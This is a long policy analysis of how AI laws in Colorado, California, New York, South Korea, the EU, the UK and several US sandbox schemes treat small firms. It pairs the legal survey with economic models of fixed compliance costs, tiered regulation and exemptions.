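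The Act exempts many healthcare organisations from most of its duties, but not when they make employment decisions. If the dental practice uses the software to choose one receptionist from thirty applicants, it will probably have to give the other twenty-nine an explanation within 30 days. It must also offer them a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", which may let a small firm do less than a large one, though the attorney general has not yet clarified the phrase. The practice can give the required pre-decision notice by posting it prominently where people apply.

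Violations can cost up to $20,000 each, according to the National Law Review, but the attorney general must usually give firms 60 days to fix a problem first. Lawmakers gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little extra staff time, the department is unlikely to find many violations at small firms unless somebody complains, so the lack of an exemption may matter less in practice.

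EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new Act removes important safety and testing requirements. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that firms might still test their systems, because testing would help them defend themselves if a system discriminates. Courts will divide the fault between developer and deployer, and neither can shift its share to the other by contract. The argument is plausible for a large company with assets to protect, but less so for a start-up with little money. A rejected applicant may also never learn enough to sue.

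Colorado offers little evidence about the effects of a size exemption. The new Act doesn't repeal the 2024 Act until 1 January 2027, so on a literal reading the 2024 Act has been formally in force since 30 June 2026. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that in April a federal court barred the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 Act or any replacement until 14 days after a ruling in a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Researchers therefore can't compare firms above and below the 50-person threshold while the law is being enforced. From 2028 the attorney general must publish the number of enforcement actions, with separate counts for developers and deployers but not for firms of different sizes.

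### Laws for the largest developers

California and New York also use size thresholds, but set them much higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It concerns catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, from the most powerful models. The act has two thresholds.

The first is computing power. A company is a "frontier developer" if it trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, which would likely cost tens of millions of dollars or more. The count includes later fine-tuning (further training to adapt the model), but only computing power the company itself uses. A start-up that uses little computing power to adapt someone else's frontier model is therefore not covered.

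The second is revenue. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must also send summaries of their assessments of risks from internal model use to the state, and give staff an anonymous way to report dangers.

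Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million have fewer duties. They must publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect protections for whistleblowers. But the law's main penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. The independent laboratory with €5 million in turnover and €1 billion in the bank could train a model as powerful as any on the market and not need a safety framework until its revenue passed the threshold. That is an odd result for a law about catastrophe, because having few paying customers does not make a model less dangerous.

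The revenue test is presumably meant to protect new laboratories, and it may do so. But few start-ups can afford the training, so the test helps only a small group of well-funded ones. The computing threshold has a much larger effect on who is covered.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended Act applies from January 2027 and puts its main duties on developers above California's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation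 and $3 million for later ones.

New York's original test measured what a company spent on its models, so it would have covered a well-funded laboratory with no sales. The final version measures revenue instead, which lets that laboratory avoid the heaviest duties. But it also gives companies similar definitions in both states, which saves them some legal work.

Almost every small AI firm falls outside both laws, including the hiring start-up and all its customers. Neither law was written for the harms such firms are likely to cause, such as biased hiring, so falling outside them does not mean those harms go unregulated. The thresholds would leave a more worrying gap if smaller models became capable of catastrophic harm. California has partly anticipated this by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

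### South Korea and California's privacy rules

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, sets general duties and a few special ones that apply only above certain thresholds. Companies of every size must tell users when a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, the Korean counterpart of high-risk systems. Suppliers of high-impact systems, including small firms, must also manage risks, provide human oversight and keep documentation. The Act directs the government to give smaller companies priority in its support programmes, so most of the help comes as subsidies and advice.

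Extra safety duties begin at 10^26 training operations, for models that also meet further tests of how advanced and how risky they are. A separate threshold applies to foreign companies without an office in South Korea. They must appoint a local representative if they meet any one of three main tests:

- total annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (very roughly $700 million)
- annual revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million)
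- an average of at least 1 million daily users in South Korea

A company needs to meet only one of the tests to be covered, so having few staff doesn't exempt it, and neither does having no revenue if it has many users. But the duty is light, and the maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

California's privacy regulator uses a similar structure for automated decisions. Its rules apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers. The law covers a business if it has more than about $26.6 million in annual revenue, if it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 people or households, or if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. These businesses must notify people before using certain automated systems for decisions about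 matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and in many cases must let them opt out. Businesses already using such systems have until January 2027 to comply.

An ordinary dental practice meets none of these tests, so it could use the hiring software in California without giving the notice it would owe in Colorado. This difference is useful for the argument about the unsafe long tail. Once both sets of rules apply, researchers could compare how small employers in the two states use such systems, although the states differ in many other ways too.

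### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal politicians often mention small firms when they argue for overriding state AI laws, but the main attempts so far have not treated small firms differently. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, which would have protected developers of all sizes equally. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

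In Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, President Trump argued that differing state AI laws are especially hard on start-ups. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law to override them. The exceptions he suggested for that draft depend on subject, such as child safety, not on company size. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 Act, and the Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit against the Act, the first time it had joined a challenge to a state AI law. As of July 2026, the pressure that had changed Colorado's law had come from the order and the lawsuit, not from an act of Congress.

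The argument for overriding state AI laws to protect start-ups is somewhat reasonable for laws like Colorado's, which apply to firms of every size. A start-up that sells hiring software nationwide may have to prepare different notices and documents for each state. The argument is weak for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because almost all start-ups are below their thresholds. Overriding those two laws would mainly relieve companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

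### One firm under each law

Suppose a company has 30 employees, $600 million in annual revenue and millions of users, including many in California and South Korea. It sells an AI assistant that employers also use to rank job applicants, and it uses the assistant for its own hiring. The company is small by headcount but large by revenue and reach. Despite its revenue, the EU might class it as an SME if its balance sheet were under €43 million.

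Whether a law covers this company depends partly on how the law combines its tests. The failed Colorado bill of August 2025 would have exempted it for its headcount of 30 alone. Under SB 53, the full duties apply only to a company that exceeds both thresholds. This company would have none of those duties if it built its product on another developer's model, but it would have all of them, despite its small staff, if it trained a frontier model itself. California's privacy rules and South Korea's rule on local representatives would cover the company if it met just one of their tests.

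| Law | Yardstick | Threshold | Duties lifted below it | The 30-person firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 Act | Staff | 50 | Deployers: risk programme, impact assessments, website statement | As a developer, no relief. As a deployer, relief only if it doesn't train the system on its own data and meets the other conditions |
| Colorado, bill of spring 2025 (failed) | Developers: investment, revenue, age and decisions. Deployers: staff | Developers: $10 million, $5 million, 5 years and 10,000 decisions, later fewer. Deployers: 500 staff, falling to 100 | Developers: some documentation and a public statement. Deployers: several duties, including appeals | As a developer, no relief. As a deployer, relief on similar conditions |
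| Colorado, bill of August 2025 (failed) | Staff or revenue | 250 staff or $5 million | All | Exempt |
| Colorado, 2026 Act | None | None | None | Fully covered |
| California, SB 53 | Computing power and revenue | 10^26 operations and $500 million | Below the first: all. Below only the second: safety framework and some reporting | Full duties if it trained a frontier model, otherwise none |
| New York, RAISE Act | Computing power and revenue | 10^26 operations and $500 million | Main safety duties | Main duties if it trained a frontier model, otherwise none |
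| South Korea, safety duties | Computing power and risk | 10^26 operations, plus further tests | Extra safety duties only | Extra duties only if its model meets the tests |
| South Korea, local representative | Revenue or users | Any of the three main tests | Appointing a representative | Must appoint one if it has no office there |
| California, automated decisions | Revenue or personal data | About $26.6 million, 100,000 people or households, or half of revenue from data | Notice, opt-out and access to information | Covered when it uses such a system for its own decisions |

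## How AI regulatory sandboxes work

The word "sandbox" covers two different arrangements. In the EU's AI sandboxes, an authority helps a firm work towards compliance with the law as it stands. In a waiver sandbox, the authority suspends some of the firm's legal duties during a supervised test, so the arrangement is closer to a temporary exemption.

CIPL (2025), a data policy think tank, credits the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, with establishing the sandbox as a distinct concept in 2016. CIPL describes a properly designed sandbox as "collaborative compliance", in which the regulator and the firm work out together how a new product can meet the law. This description fits the EU design well but leaves out what attracts most firms to a waiver.

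### Getting into an EU sandbox

Every member state must have at least one national AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other countries. The European Parliament and Council postponed the deadline by a year in the 2026 amendment. The European Commission drafted detailed rules in December 2025 and adopted the final version on 10 November 2026, as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, reproduces the regulation's recitals.

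An authority has three months to answer an application, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the amended *Article 58*. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and the eight-person hiring start-up applies at once, the answer might not arrive until 2 November 2027, a month before the high-risk rules start to apply to hiring software. Countries may open their sandboxes sooner, as Spain has, and the Commission encourages pilots even where a government has not yet formally designated its authorities.

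Any provider or prospective provider may apply, alone or together with a deployer. The authority then considers, among other things:

- whether the project raises a real legal or practical difficulty
- how much the authority and the rest of the sector could learn from it
- whether it serves the public interest
- how mature the proposal is
- how innovative the system is

Innovation can mean a new use for existing technology or a new way of meeting the legal requirements. A competent but ordinary ranking tool might still score badly on innovation, even though its makers may need as much legal help as those of a novel one. Authorities can also limit the number of places to what their staff can handle and temporarily give some sectors preference. Rejected applicants are entitled to reasons and may appeal.

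The 2025 draft included another criterion, the "economic viability" of the project. The EU institutions' data protection supervisor, the EDPS, objected in March 2026 that authorities might find this impossible to judge and that it appears nowhere in the AI Act. The criterion could have hurt start-ups in particular, since many have no proven business yet. Viability does not appear in the Commission's explanation of the selection criteria in the final recitals.

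SMEs get priority access to sandboxes if they meet the selection criteria and have a registered office or branch in the EU. They take part free of charge, except for exceptional costs, which the authority must announce in advance. The authority may charge other companies, including small mid-caps, the actual cost of the service. Priority doesn't increase the number of places when an authority has only enough staff for a few projects.

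The AI Office may open its own EU-level sandbox, where small mid-caps would share the priority. It would cover only systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Few small firms make either kind. The hiring start-up builds on another company's model, so it would normally have to use a national sandbox. The independent laboratory that sells a chatbot based on its own model would qualify for the EU sandbox, but the Act doesn't oblige the AI Office to open one. Until the Office does, the laboratory may struggle to find a sandbox whose authority has power over its chatbot.

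### From the plan to the exit report

A successful applicant agrees a sandbox plan with the authority. The plan sets out the project's objectives, conditions, timetable and methods, the safeguards against risk, and the support the authority will give. The hiring start-up might want to know which data on past hires it can use to test for bias, and how large a gap between groups of applicants would count as a failure. According to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the work can take place on physical premises, online or both. How long a project stays in the sandbox depends on its complexity, and the authority can extend that time.

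During the project, the authority advises the firm on what the law requires and helps it identify and reduce risks. The authority keeps its ordinary powers. If testing reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the firm must reduce it. If the risk can't be reduced effectively, the authority can suspend the test or the firm's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office.

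The EDPS pointed out that an authority that mostly deals with product safety might have to decide whether a system threatens fundamental rights, yet the Act gives it no explicit guidance on consulting the bodies that specialise in them. In the final recitals, the Commission provides for such bodies to take part "as appropriate" when a project raises questions within their remit, but the sandbox authority still has to recognise that it needs their help.

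Article 59 lets some sandbox participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, under strict conditions, but only to develop systems that serve a public interest in fields such as health, energy or transport. The hiring start-up doesn't qualify. It needs a basis in ordinary data protection law for every set of applicants' records it uses, and admission to a sandbox doesn't provide one. The EDPS asked the Commission to state this in a recital, but the final recitals don't include it. A founder who relies on them alone could easily miss the requirement.

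When a firm finishes its time in the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. If the firm asks, the authority also provides written proof of what the firm did successfully. Authorities in other member states must recognise participation in the same way, so a start-up that tested its product in Portugal can rely on the documents in Germany.

These documents don't certify the product. The Commission states in the recitals that leaving a sandbox is neither approval to sell the system nor a presumption that it complies. Under the rule Prighter reproduces, inspectors and notified bodies must take the report and proof "positively into account", to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". A maker of diagnostic software might therefore save some weeks with its notified body. For the hiring start-up, which has no outside assessor, the main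 benefits are the advice and a document to show an inspector later.

Other firms benefit only if the lessons become public. An exit report appears on the EU's information platform only if both the participant and the authority agree, and a company has reason to refuse if the report describes its mistakes. The EDPS found the draft unclear about whether an authority could still publish the key findings without that agreement. Regardless, authorities must publish annual reports on their sandboxes' progress, or at least abstracts of them.

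### Testing in real-world conditions

Laboratory tests of a hiring tool can't fully show whether recruiters will follow its rankings too readily or ignore them. The start-up might therefore ask three employers to try its software on real vacancies before it goes on sale. The start-up can run this trial inside a sandbox, where the testing plan is part of the sandbox plan, or outside one under Article 60.

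Outside a sandbox, the start-up submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the start-up may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval. It must also register the test and meet several conditions:

- The test lasts no longer than necessary, with a maximum of six months and one extension of up to six more.
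- The people involved give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and have their data deleted.
- Qualified people at the start-up and the employers oversee the test.
- The employers can disregard or reverse whatever the system recommends.

Consent is an awkward safeguard in hiring because applicants may fear that refusing will count against them, even if the employer promises otherwise. The employer would need a credible way to consider those who refuse, such as having a recruiter read every application without seeing the ranking.

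Inside the sandbox, the authority and the firm agree on specific safeguards. The firm probably gets more scrutiny this way than it would outside if an overworked office let the 30 days pass without responding. It must also apply for a place, so a small firm in a hurry may prefer to test outside, without the authority's guidance or the sandbox's protection from fines.

The 2026 amendment expanded the testing allowed outside sandboxes. Article 60 used to cover only the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring. It now also covers AI in many regulated products, including medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of AI in products such as cars and aircraft, which have their own approval systems. A state that does so must first adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission. Article 60a copies most of the conditions in Article 60 but omits the requirement that the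 system's decisions be reversible, presumably because some decisions in these products, such as a car's braking, can't be reversed.

### Protection from fines and liability for damage

A sandbox participant can avoid administrative fines under the AI Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan, respects the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. A start-up would not be fined for an honest mistake made while following the authority's advice, but it could be fined for hiding bad test results or enrolling twice as many applicants as agreed.

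This protection has limited value because most of a provider's duties under the AI Act begin only when the product goes on the market, whereas the GDPR applies as soon as the start-up handles applicants' data. With a turnover of €2 million, the start-up can be fined at most €60,000 for most breaches of the AI Act, but the maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million.

Article 57 extends the protection to other laws only if the authority responsible for the law in question actively took part in supervising the system and advised the firm on how to comply. The start-up therefore has a strong reason to involve the data protection authority from the beginning. In the final recitals, the Commission also calls for that authority to supervise any project that uses personal data. If the authority is formally a supervisor but takes no active part, the firm might find out later that it was never protected.

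A participant remains liable under EU and national law for damage the experiment causes to others. If an applicant is denied a job because of unlawful discrimination in the start-up's test, the applicant can still sue, and the firm's good record in the sandbox is at most evidence that it took care. This is fair to the applicant, who gains nothing from the start-up's arrangement with the regulator, but it leaves a small firm exposed to the cost that could most easily bankrupt it.

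### What the Council's recommendation adds

On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed a non-binding recommendation on common principles for sandboxes in general. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that the Commission's September proposal seems a modest exercise in coordination but is also a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

The Council accepts that a sandbox may include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, as The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports. The Council asks governments to set clear conditions on who may take part, who is liable, how to protect intellectual property and confidential information, and how a product can reach the market after the test. It also asks them to have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm,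 and to agree in advance how authorities will divide responsibility for sandboxes that cross borders.

The recommendation will probably have little direct effect on AI Act sandboxes. According to Europalov, the Commission proposed the framework for areas that EU sandbox legislation doesn't yet cover, whereas AI sandboxes now have their own binding rules. The recommendation matters more where national law hinders an AI product. A government could, for instance, relax its own licensing rules for a test, but it couldn't use the recommendation to suspend the AI Act. A start-up might then have to join two sandboxes for one product, one to get national rules waived and the other to get help with EU rules.

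The Council also encourages governments to collect and analyse results and to develop joint guidance on evaluation. This would make it easier to tell whether a sandbox helped its participants or just admitted firms that would have done well anyway.

### Waiver sandboxes and Utah's prescription pilot

The American schemes and the UK's plan are based on a different view of the problem, which is that some existing rules assume a human will do a job and so block a machine that might do it well. The table compares them with the EU design.

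| Scheme | What the authority can lift | What still binds the firm | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Administrative fines, on conditions | All legal duties, and liability for damage | Set in the plan, extendable |
| Utah | State rules named in an agreement, or the penalties for breaking them | All other state rules, and federal law | 12 months, with one extension of up to 12 |
| Texas | State licences and other rules named in the approval | The state's bans on certain AI practices, and federal law | 36 months, extendable for good cause |
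| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Federal rules named in a waiver | Other federal rules, and state law | 2 years, renewable up to a total of 10 |
| UK AI Growth Lab (planned) | Particular regulations | Core protections, including safety and workers' rights | Limited, length not fixed |

Utah created its scheme in a 2024 law and put its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in charge. A company applies for a "regulatory mitigation agreement", a contract with the office and any other state agency concerned. The agreement limits the number and type of users, lists the safeguards and specifies the relief, which can be a change to a rule, a lower fine or time to correct a violation before any penalty. All rules that the agreement doesn't mention still apply.

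Applicants must show that they have the technical skill to run the test, a plan to monitor and limit its risks, and enough money to meet their obligations. They must also show that the likely benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks of relaxed enforcement. The financial requirement protects patients and customers from companies that could not compensate them, but it may also keep out some of the smallest start-ups.

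An acne pilot in Utah shows how such an agreement can loosen supervision in stages. State law normally allows only licensed clinicians to prescribe. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has also issued new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported that month. Nolla's system makes the first choice of drug instead of renewing one a doctor chose earlier. To limit the danger, the state lets it choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

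| Stage | What the physician does | What a mistake would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Patients 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect | The physician can stop it before the patient gets the drug |
| Patients 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | The patient may already be using the drug |
| After patient 500 | Checks a weekly sample | The physician may never see it |

These numbers are enough to catch common errors but not rare ones. Suppose the system chooses badly for one patient in 100 and the physician recognises every bad choice. The chance of seeing at least one bad choice among the first 100 patients is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and among the first 500 it is over 99%. But if the error affects one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing it among the first 500 is only about 39%. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, where most mistakes would cause irritation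 or wasted time, but the same schedule would be far too short for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000.

The design allows more oversight than an ordinary size exemption. A small firm exempt from a rule may never have to show anyone its results, while Nolla must let a physician look at them, and the state can change or end the arrangement. How well this works depends on whether the state is willing to stop a popular service after a few worrying cases.

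### Texas and the proposed federal SANDBOX Act

Texas has had a broader scheme since January 2026. Its Department of Information Resources can let a company test an AI system without a state licence it would otherwise need. During the test, neither the attorney general nor a state agency may punish the company for breaking a rule the department has waived. The department can't waive the bans in the state's AI law, including those on systems developed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully.

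An applicant must describe the system's benefits and its possible effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain what it will do if something goes wrong. Participants then report quarterly on performance, risks and feedback from the people affected. Texas doesn't require a fixed sequence of human checks like the one in the acne pilot, so how strictly the department supervises participants will depend heavily on what it demands in each case.

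Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, proposed a federal sandbox in September 2025. Under the SANDBOX Act, a company would ask the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver or modification of federal rules that hold back its AI product. It would have to identify the rules, describe the risks and explain how it would reduce them. The agencies that enforce the rules would review the request, normally within 90 days. Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total.

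Cruz argues that many federal rules predate modern AI, and that developers need room to test products while officials find out which rules are obsolete. He says companies with waivers would still have to manage risks and answer for harm, so the waivers would not be a free pass. The White House office would also report to Congress on rules that should be amended or repealed. The chance to learn which rules to change is the best argument for the bill, because an agency that has never waived a rule can only guess what would happen without it.

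Opponents, including the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, see the bill as a way around protections that the public relies on. Several of its terms support that worry. The White House office could overrule an agency that refused a waiver, even though the agency would usually know far more about the danger. An agency that missed its deadline could have its silence treated as agreement, which favours applicants whenever the agency is short of staff. Tests could also run for ten years, by which time most AI products would have changed greatly and the waiver would in effect have become the firm's normal legal position.

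The bill's value to small firms is also doubtful. Companies of any size could apply, and a large one can more easily pay lawyers to search federal regulations for rules worth waiving. If it obtained a waiver and its smaller rivals did not, the bill would strengthen its position against them. Publishing each waiver and offering it to every comparable firm would reduce this problem but put more people at risk if the waiver turned out to be a mistake.

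### The UK's AI Growth Lab plan

The British government published its plan for an AI Growth Lab in October 2025 and asked for evidence on how to design it. Companies would test AI products under close supervision while the lab suspended or modified particular regulations. The government suggested healthcare, professional services, transport and advanced manufacturing as possible fields. It did not decide whether to run the lab centrally or give each sandbox to a lead regulator. A central lab could handle a product that falls under several regulators, so a small firm would not have to negotiate with each of them. A specialist regulator would be more likely to notice a danger in its own field.

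The lab would be able to stop a test and penalise a company that broke its conditions. If a test went well, the government could make the change to the rules permanent for everyone, so later firms would benefit without applying. Ministers would need new powers from Parliament for much of this.

Under the plan, the lab cannot relax rules on consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections or intellectual property. The rules it could relax are mostly procedural, such as a requirement for a qualified person to carry out or sign off a task. These will be hard to separate from safety rules, because many of them exist to keep people safe. For example, requiring a clinician to approve each prescription is partly a formality for an acne cream, but it may be the only safeguard against a fatal dose of a stronger drug.

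## Economic theory: who bears the cost of rules and of exemptions

Some economic models show how uniform rules can keep small firms out of a market, and others show how exempting small firms can leave harm unchecked. Most of these models predate modern AI and deal with factories, securities or websites. Their results depend mainly on how much of the compliance cost is fixed and how much harm a rule prevents, and AI may change both.

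### Fixed costs and entry

Suppose a safety rule costs every provider €200,000 a year for legal advice, documentation and test procedures. The burden on each firm is this fixed cost, F, divided by the firm's revenue, R. That is 10% for a start-up with €2 million in revenue and 0.1% for a company with €200 million.

Bradford (2004), in *Does Size Matter?*, treats the cost of a regulation as a fixed sum plus a part that grows with the firm's size. In his invented example, an agency orders changes to basketball shoes. Each manufacturer has to work out the requirements and redesign its shoes once, however many pairs it sells, but the cost of extra material depends on output. Small firms can sometimes share the fixed part by hiring a specialist who serves many clients, but the specialist often charges a firm with 50 employees as much as one with 100.

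A fixed cost deters entry by raising the revenue a firm needs to survive. Suppose a rule costs a provider €200,000 a year, and providers earn 20% of revenue before compliance. A firm then needs €1 million in revenue to cover the rule. A founder who expects €800,000 in revenue would earn €160,000 before compliance and lose €40,000 a year after it, so she stays out. She can't easily charge more, because her large rivals' costs have barely changed.

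The calculation is less convincing for start-ups with rich investors. An investor willing to lose €5 million on computing power will probably not be deterred by another €200,000. The model fits small, self-funded firms best, and it assumes they must do the same work as large ones.

### Raising rivals' costs

A large company can profit from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule hurts its rivals more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a company has €200 million in revenue and ten rivals with €2 million each. Each firm has a 20% margin and must spend €200,000 on compliance. If three rivals close and the large company wins half of their business, it gains €3 million in revenue and €600,000 in profit. After paying for compliance, it is €400,000 better off than before the rule.

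Such a company has a reason to lobby for the rule, or for procedures that only a firm with a legal department can follow easily. Pashigian's *How Large and Small Plants Fare Under Environmental Regulation* described similar conflicts of interest over American pollution policy, such as those between producers of low-sulphur and high-sulphur coal, and potentially between large and small plants. But a company's support for a rule is weak evidence of this motive, because the company may also fear that a careless competitor will cause a scandal that damages the whole industry. The gain also disappears if the customers go to a different large company.

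### A model of privacy rules

Rules can also favour large firms without giving small ones any extra paperwork. *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker, 2011) models a law that requires websites to get consent before using personal data. A generalist site covers all of a user's interests fairly well, while a specialist covers a few of them better. Each consent request takes the user the same effort, however many interests the site covers. Both kinds of site earn more if they can use data, for instance to target advertising.

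The specialist gets consent only if the improvement it offers is worth the effort:

share of interests covered × (specialist's quality − generalist's quality) > cost of consenting

For example, suppose a specialist covers 20% of a user's interests, with a quality of 10 against the generalist's 7. The improvement is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 to the user. If the burden of consenting is 0.8, the user refuses, and the specialist has to do without data. The generalist still gets consent, because the user would lose far more by giving up the generalist's service.

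| | Without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist's revenue if it enters | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Specialist's cost of entry | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Does it enter? | Yes | No |
| Generalist's revenue | 8 | 10 |

In this example, a site covering all of a user's interests would earn 10 with data and 6 without. The law leaves the user with a worse product and gives the generalist the whole market. Both firms may also invest less in quality.

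The effect is strongest where the product is free. A specialist that charges a price can offer a discount to make up for the effort. Campbell and colleagues found that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They also suggest standard consent forms that people can understand quickly. Their model leaves out any value that users place on privacy itself, so it can't show whether the law is worth having.

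Something similar could happen in AI if every employer had to vet each of its suppliers. Checking one large supplier with ten products would take less effort than checking ten small suppliers. Exempting small suppliers from paperwork wouldn't help them much, and might hurt them if it left the employer with more to find out. But employers pay for hiring software, so a small supplier could at least compete on price.

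### When lighter duties are efficient

Regulatory tiering means setting different duties for firms of different sizes. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, gave an early formal argument for it. They assumed that regulators tax harmful activity, that collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money, and that firms differ in some scarce resource, such as good managers. If compliance costs less per unit for larger firms, tiered rules can sometimes make some people better off and nobody worse off. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, points out that their model also lets the government observe each firm's type, which makes its task much easier than in real life.

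Bradford's version is simpler. He recommends an exemption wherever complying costs society more than the harm it prevents. For hiring software, size can be the number of applicants a product ranks in a year, N. If the rule also costs c per applicant and prevents harm worth b per applicant, an exemption makes sense when:

F + c × N > b × N, which means N < F / (b − c)

With F at €200,000, c at €0.10 and b at €0.50, the break-even point is 500,000 applicants. The table also includes a scaled duty with a fixed cost of €30,000 that prevents harm worth €0.40 per applicant. All the figures are invented.

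| Applicants a year | Net benefit of full duty | Net benefit of scaled duty | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | −€180,000 | −€15,000 | Exemption |
| 500,000 | €0 | €120,000 | Scaled duty |
| 3 million | €1 million | €870,000 | Full duty |

An eight-person start-up could be in any of these rows. If its product ranks three million applicants, exempting it would save €500,000 in compliance costs and allow €1.5 million in harm. If it ranks 50,000, the exemption would save €205,000 and allow €25,000 in harm.

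The answer is sensitive to b, the hardest figure to measure. If each applicant stood to lose ten times as much, the break-even point for the full duty would fall from 500,000 applicants to about 41,000, and the exemption in the first row would no longer be justified.

Exemptions also have running costs. Regulators have to check who qualifies, firms have to work out their own status, and customers may need to know whether a supplier is exempt. In the first row, a full exemption is €15,000 better than the scaled duty. If administering the exemption costs €20,000 per firm, the scaled duty is better.

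Bradford argues that a rule can close small firms without being too strict. Suppose five identical firms would each pay 100 to comply with a rule that prevents harm worth 90 per firm. Exempting them looks sensible if they stay separate. If they could merge at a cost of 50 and then comply for 350 in total, the rule would prevent harm worth 450 at a cost of 400. Society would then be better off if they merged, provided that the 50 includes any loss of competition. People who worry about entrenchment would say that this loss is the main cost of merging and the easiest to underestimate.

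### If small firms cause more harm

Richard Pierce, a law professor, rejects the assumption made so far that the harm per applicant is the same whatever the size of the firm. As Bradford reports, Pierce argues that small businesses cause a disproportionate share of the harm that regulation is meant to prevent, and would do so even without exemptions. If he is right, lighter duties would go to the firms that most need supervision. Legal Planet's *Environmental Law's Antitrust Paradox* (2021) gives the example of dry cleaners, a common source of toxic pollution. Four or five national chains might be better for the environment than tens of thousands of small shops.

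Bradford replies that even if Pierce is right about the harm, some exemption can still be efficient. A very small firm can do only limited damage, while the fixed cost of regulating it is the same as for a larger firm. The mathematics is correct, but if small firms are much more dangerous per customer, the break-even size may be so low that hardly any firm falls below it, and running the exemption could cost more than it saves.

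It is hard to tell from enforcement records whether small firms behave worse, because regulators choose whom to investigate. Anginer, Narayanan and colleagues (2012), in *Should Size Matter When Regulating Firms?*, avoided this problem by studying the backdating of stock options to a day when the share price was lower. They used grant dates and share prices to estimate how likely it was that a firm had backdated options, whether or not anyone had investigated it. Smaller firms were over-represented among the likely offenders, but the firms investigated tended to be larger. The study covers only one kind of misconduct, at companies big enough to have traded shares, so it is weak evidence about how small AI firms test their products.

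### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

The threat of lawsuits doesn't give a small firm enough reason to be careful if it can't pay the damages, so defenders of exemptions can't rely on it in that case. In Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), a person with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that causes $100,000 in liability exactly like one that causes $30,000, because the most they can lose either way is $30,000. Such people take too little care, and they also take up risky activities that they would avoid if they had to pay the full cost.

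If a product has a 2% chance each year of causing €5 million in damage, and a €40,000 test would cut that chance to 1%, the test is worth doing because it prevents €50,000 in expected damage. Whether the firm runs the test depends on its assets and on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the firm pays for any damage it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, which in this case means it skipped the test.

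| Firm's assets | Saving from the test, strict liability | Saving from the test, negligence | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| €300,000 | €3,000 | €6,000 | No |
| €2.5 million | €25,000 | €50,000 | Only under negligence |
| €50 million | €50,000 | €100,000 | Yes |

Negligence gives the firm with middling assets a stronger incentive to test than strict liability does, because testing frees it from liability altogether under negligence but only makes a payout less likely under strict liability. Neither rule gives the poorest firm enough incentive to test.

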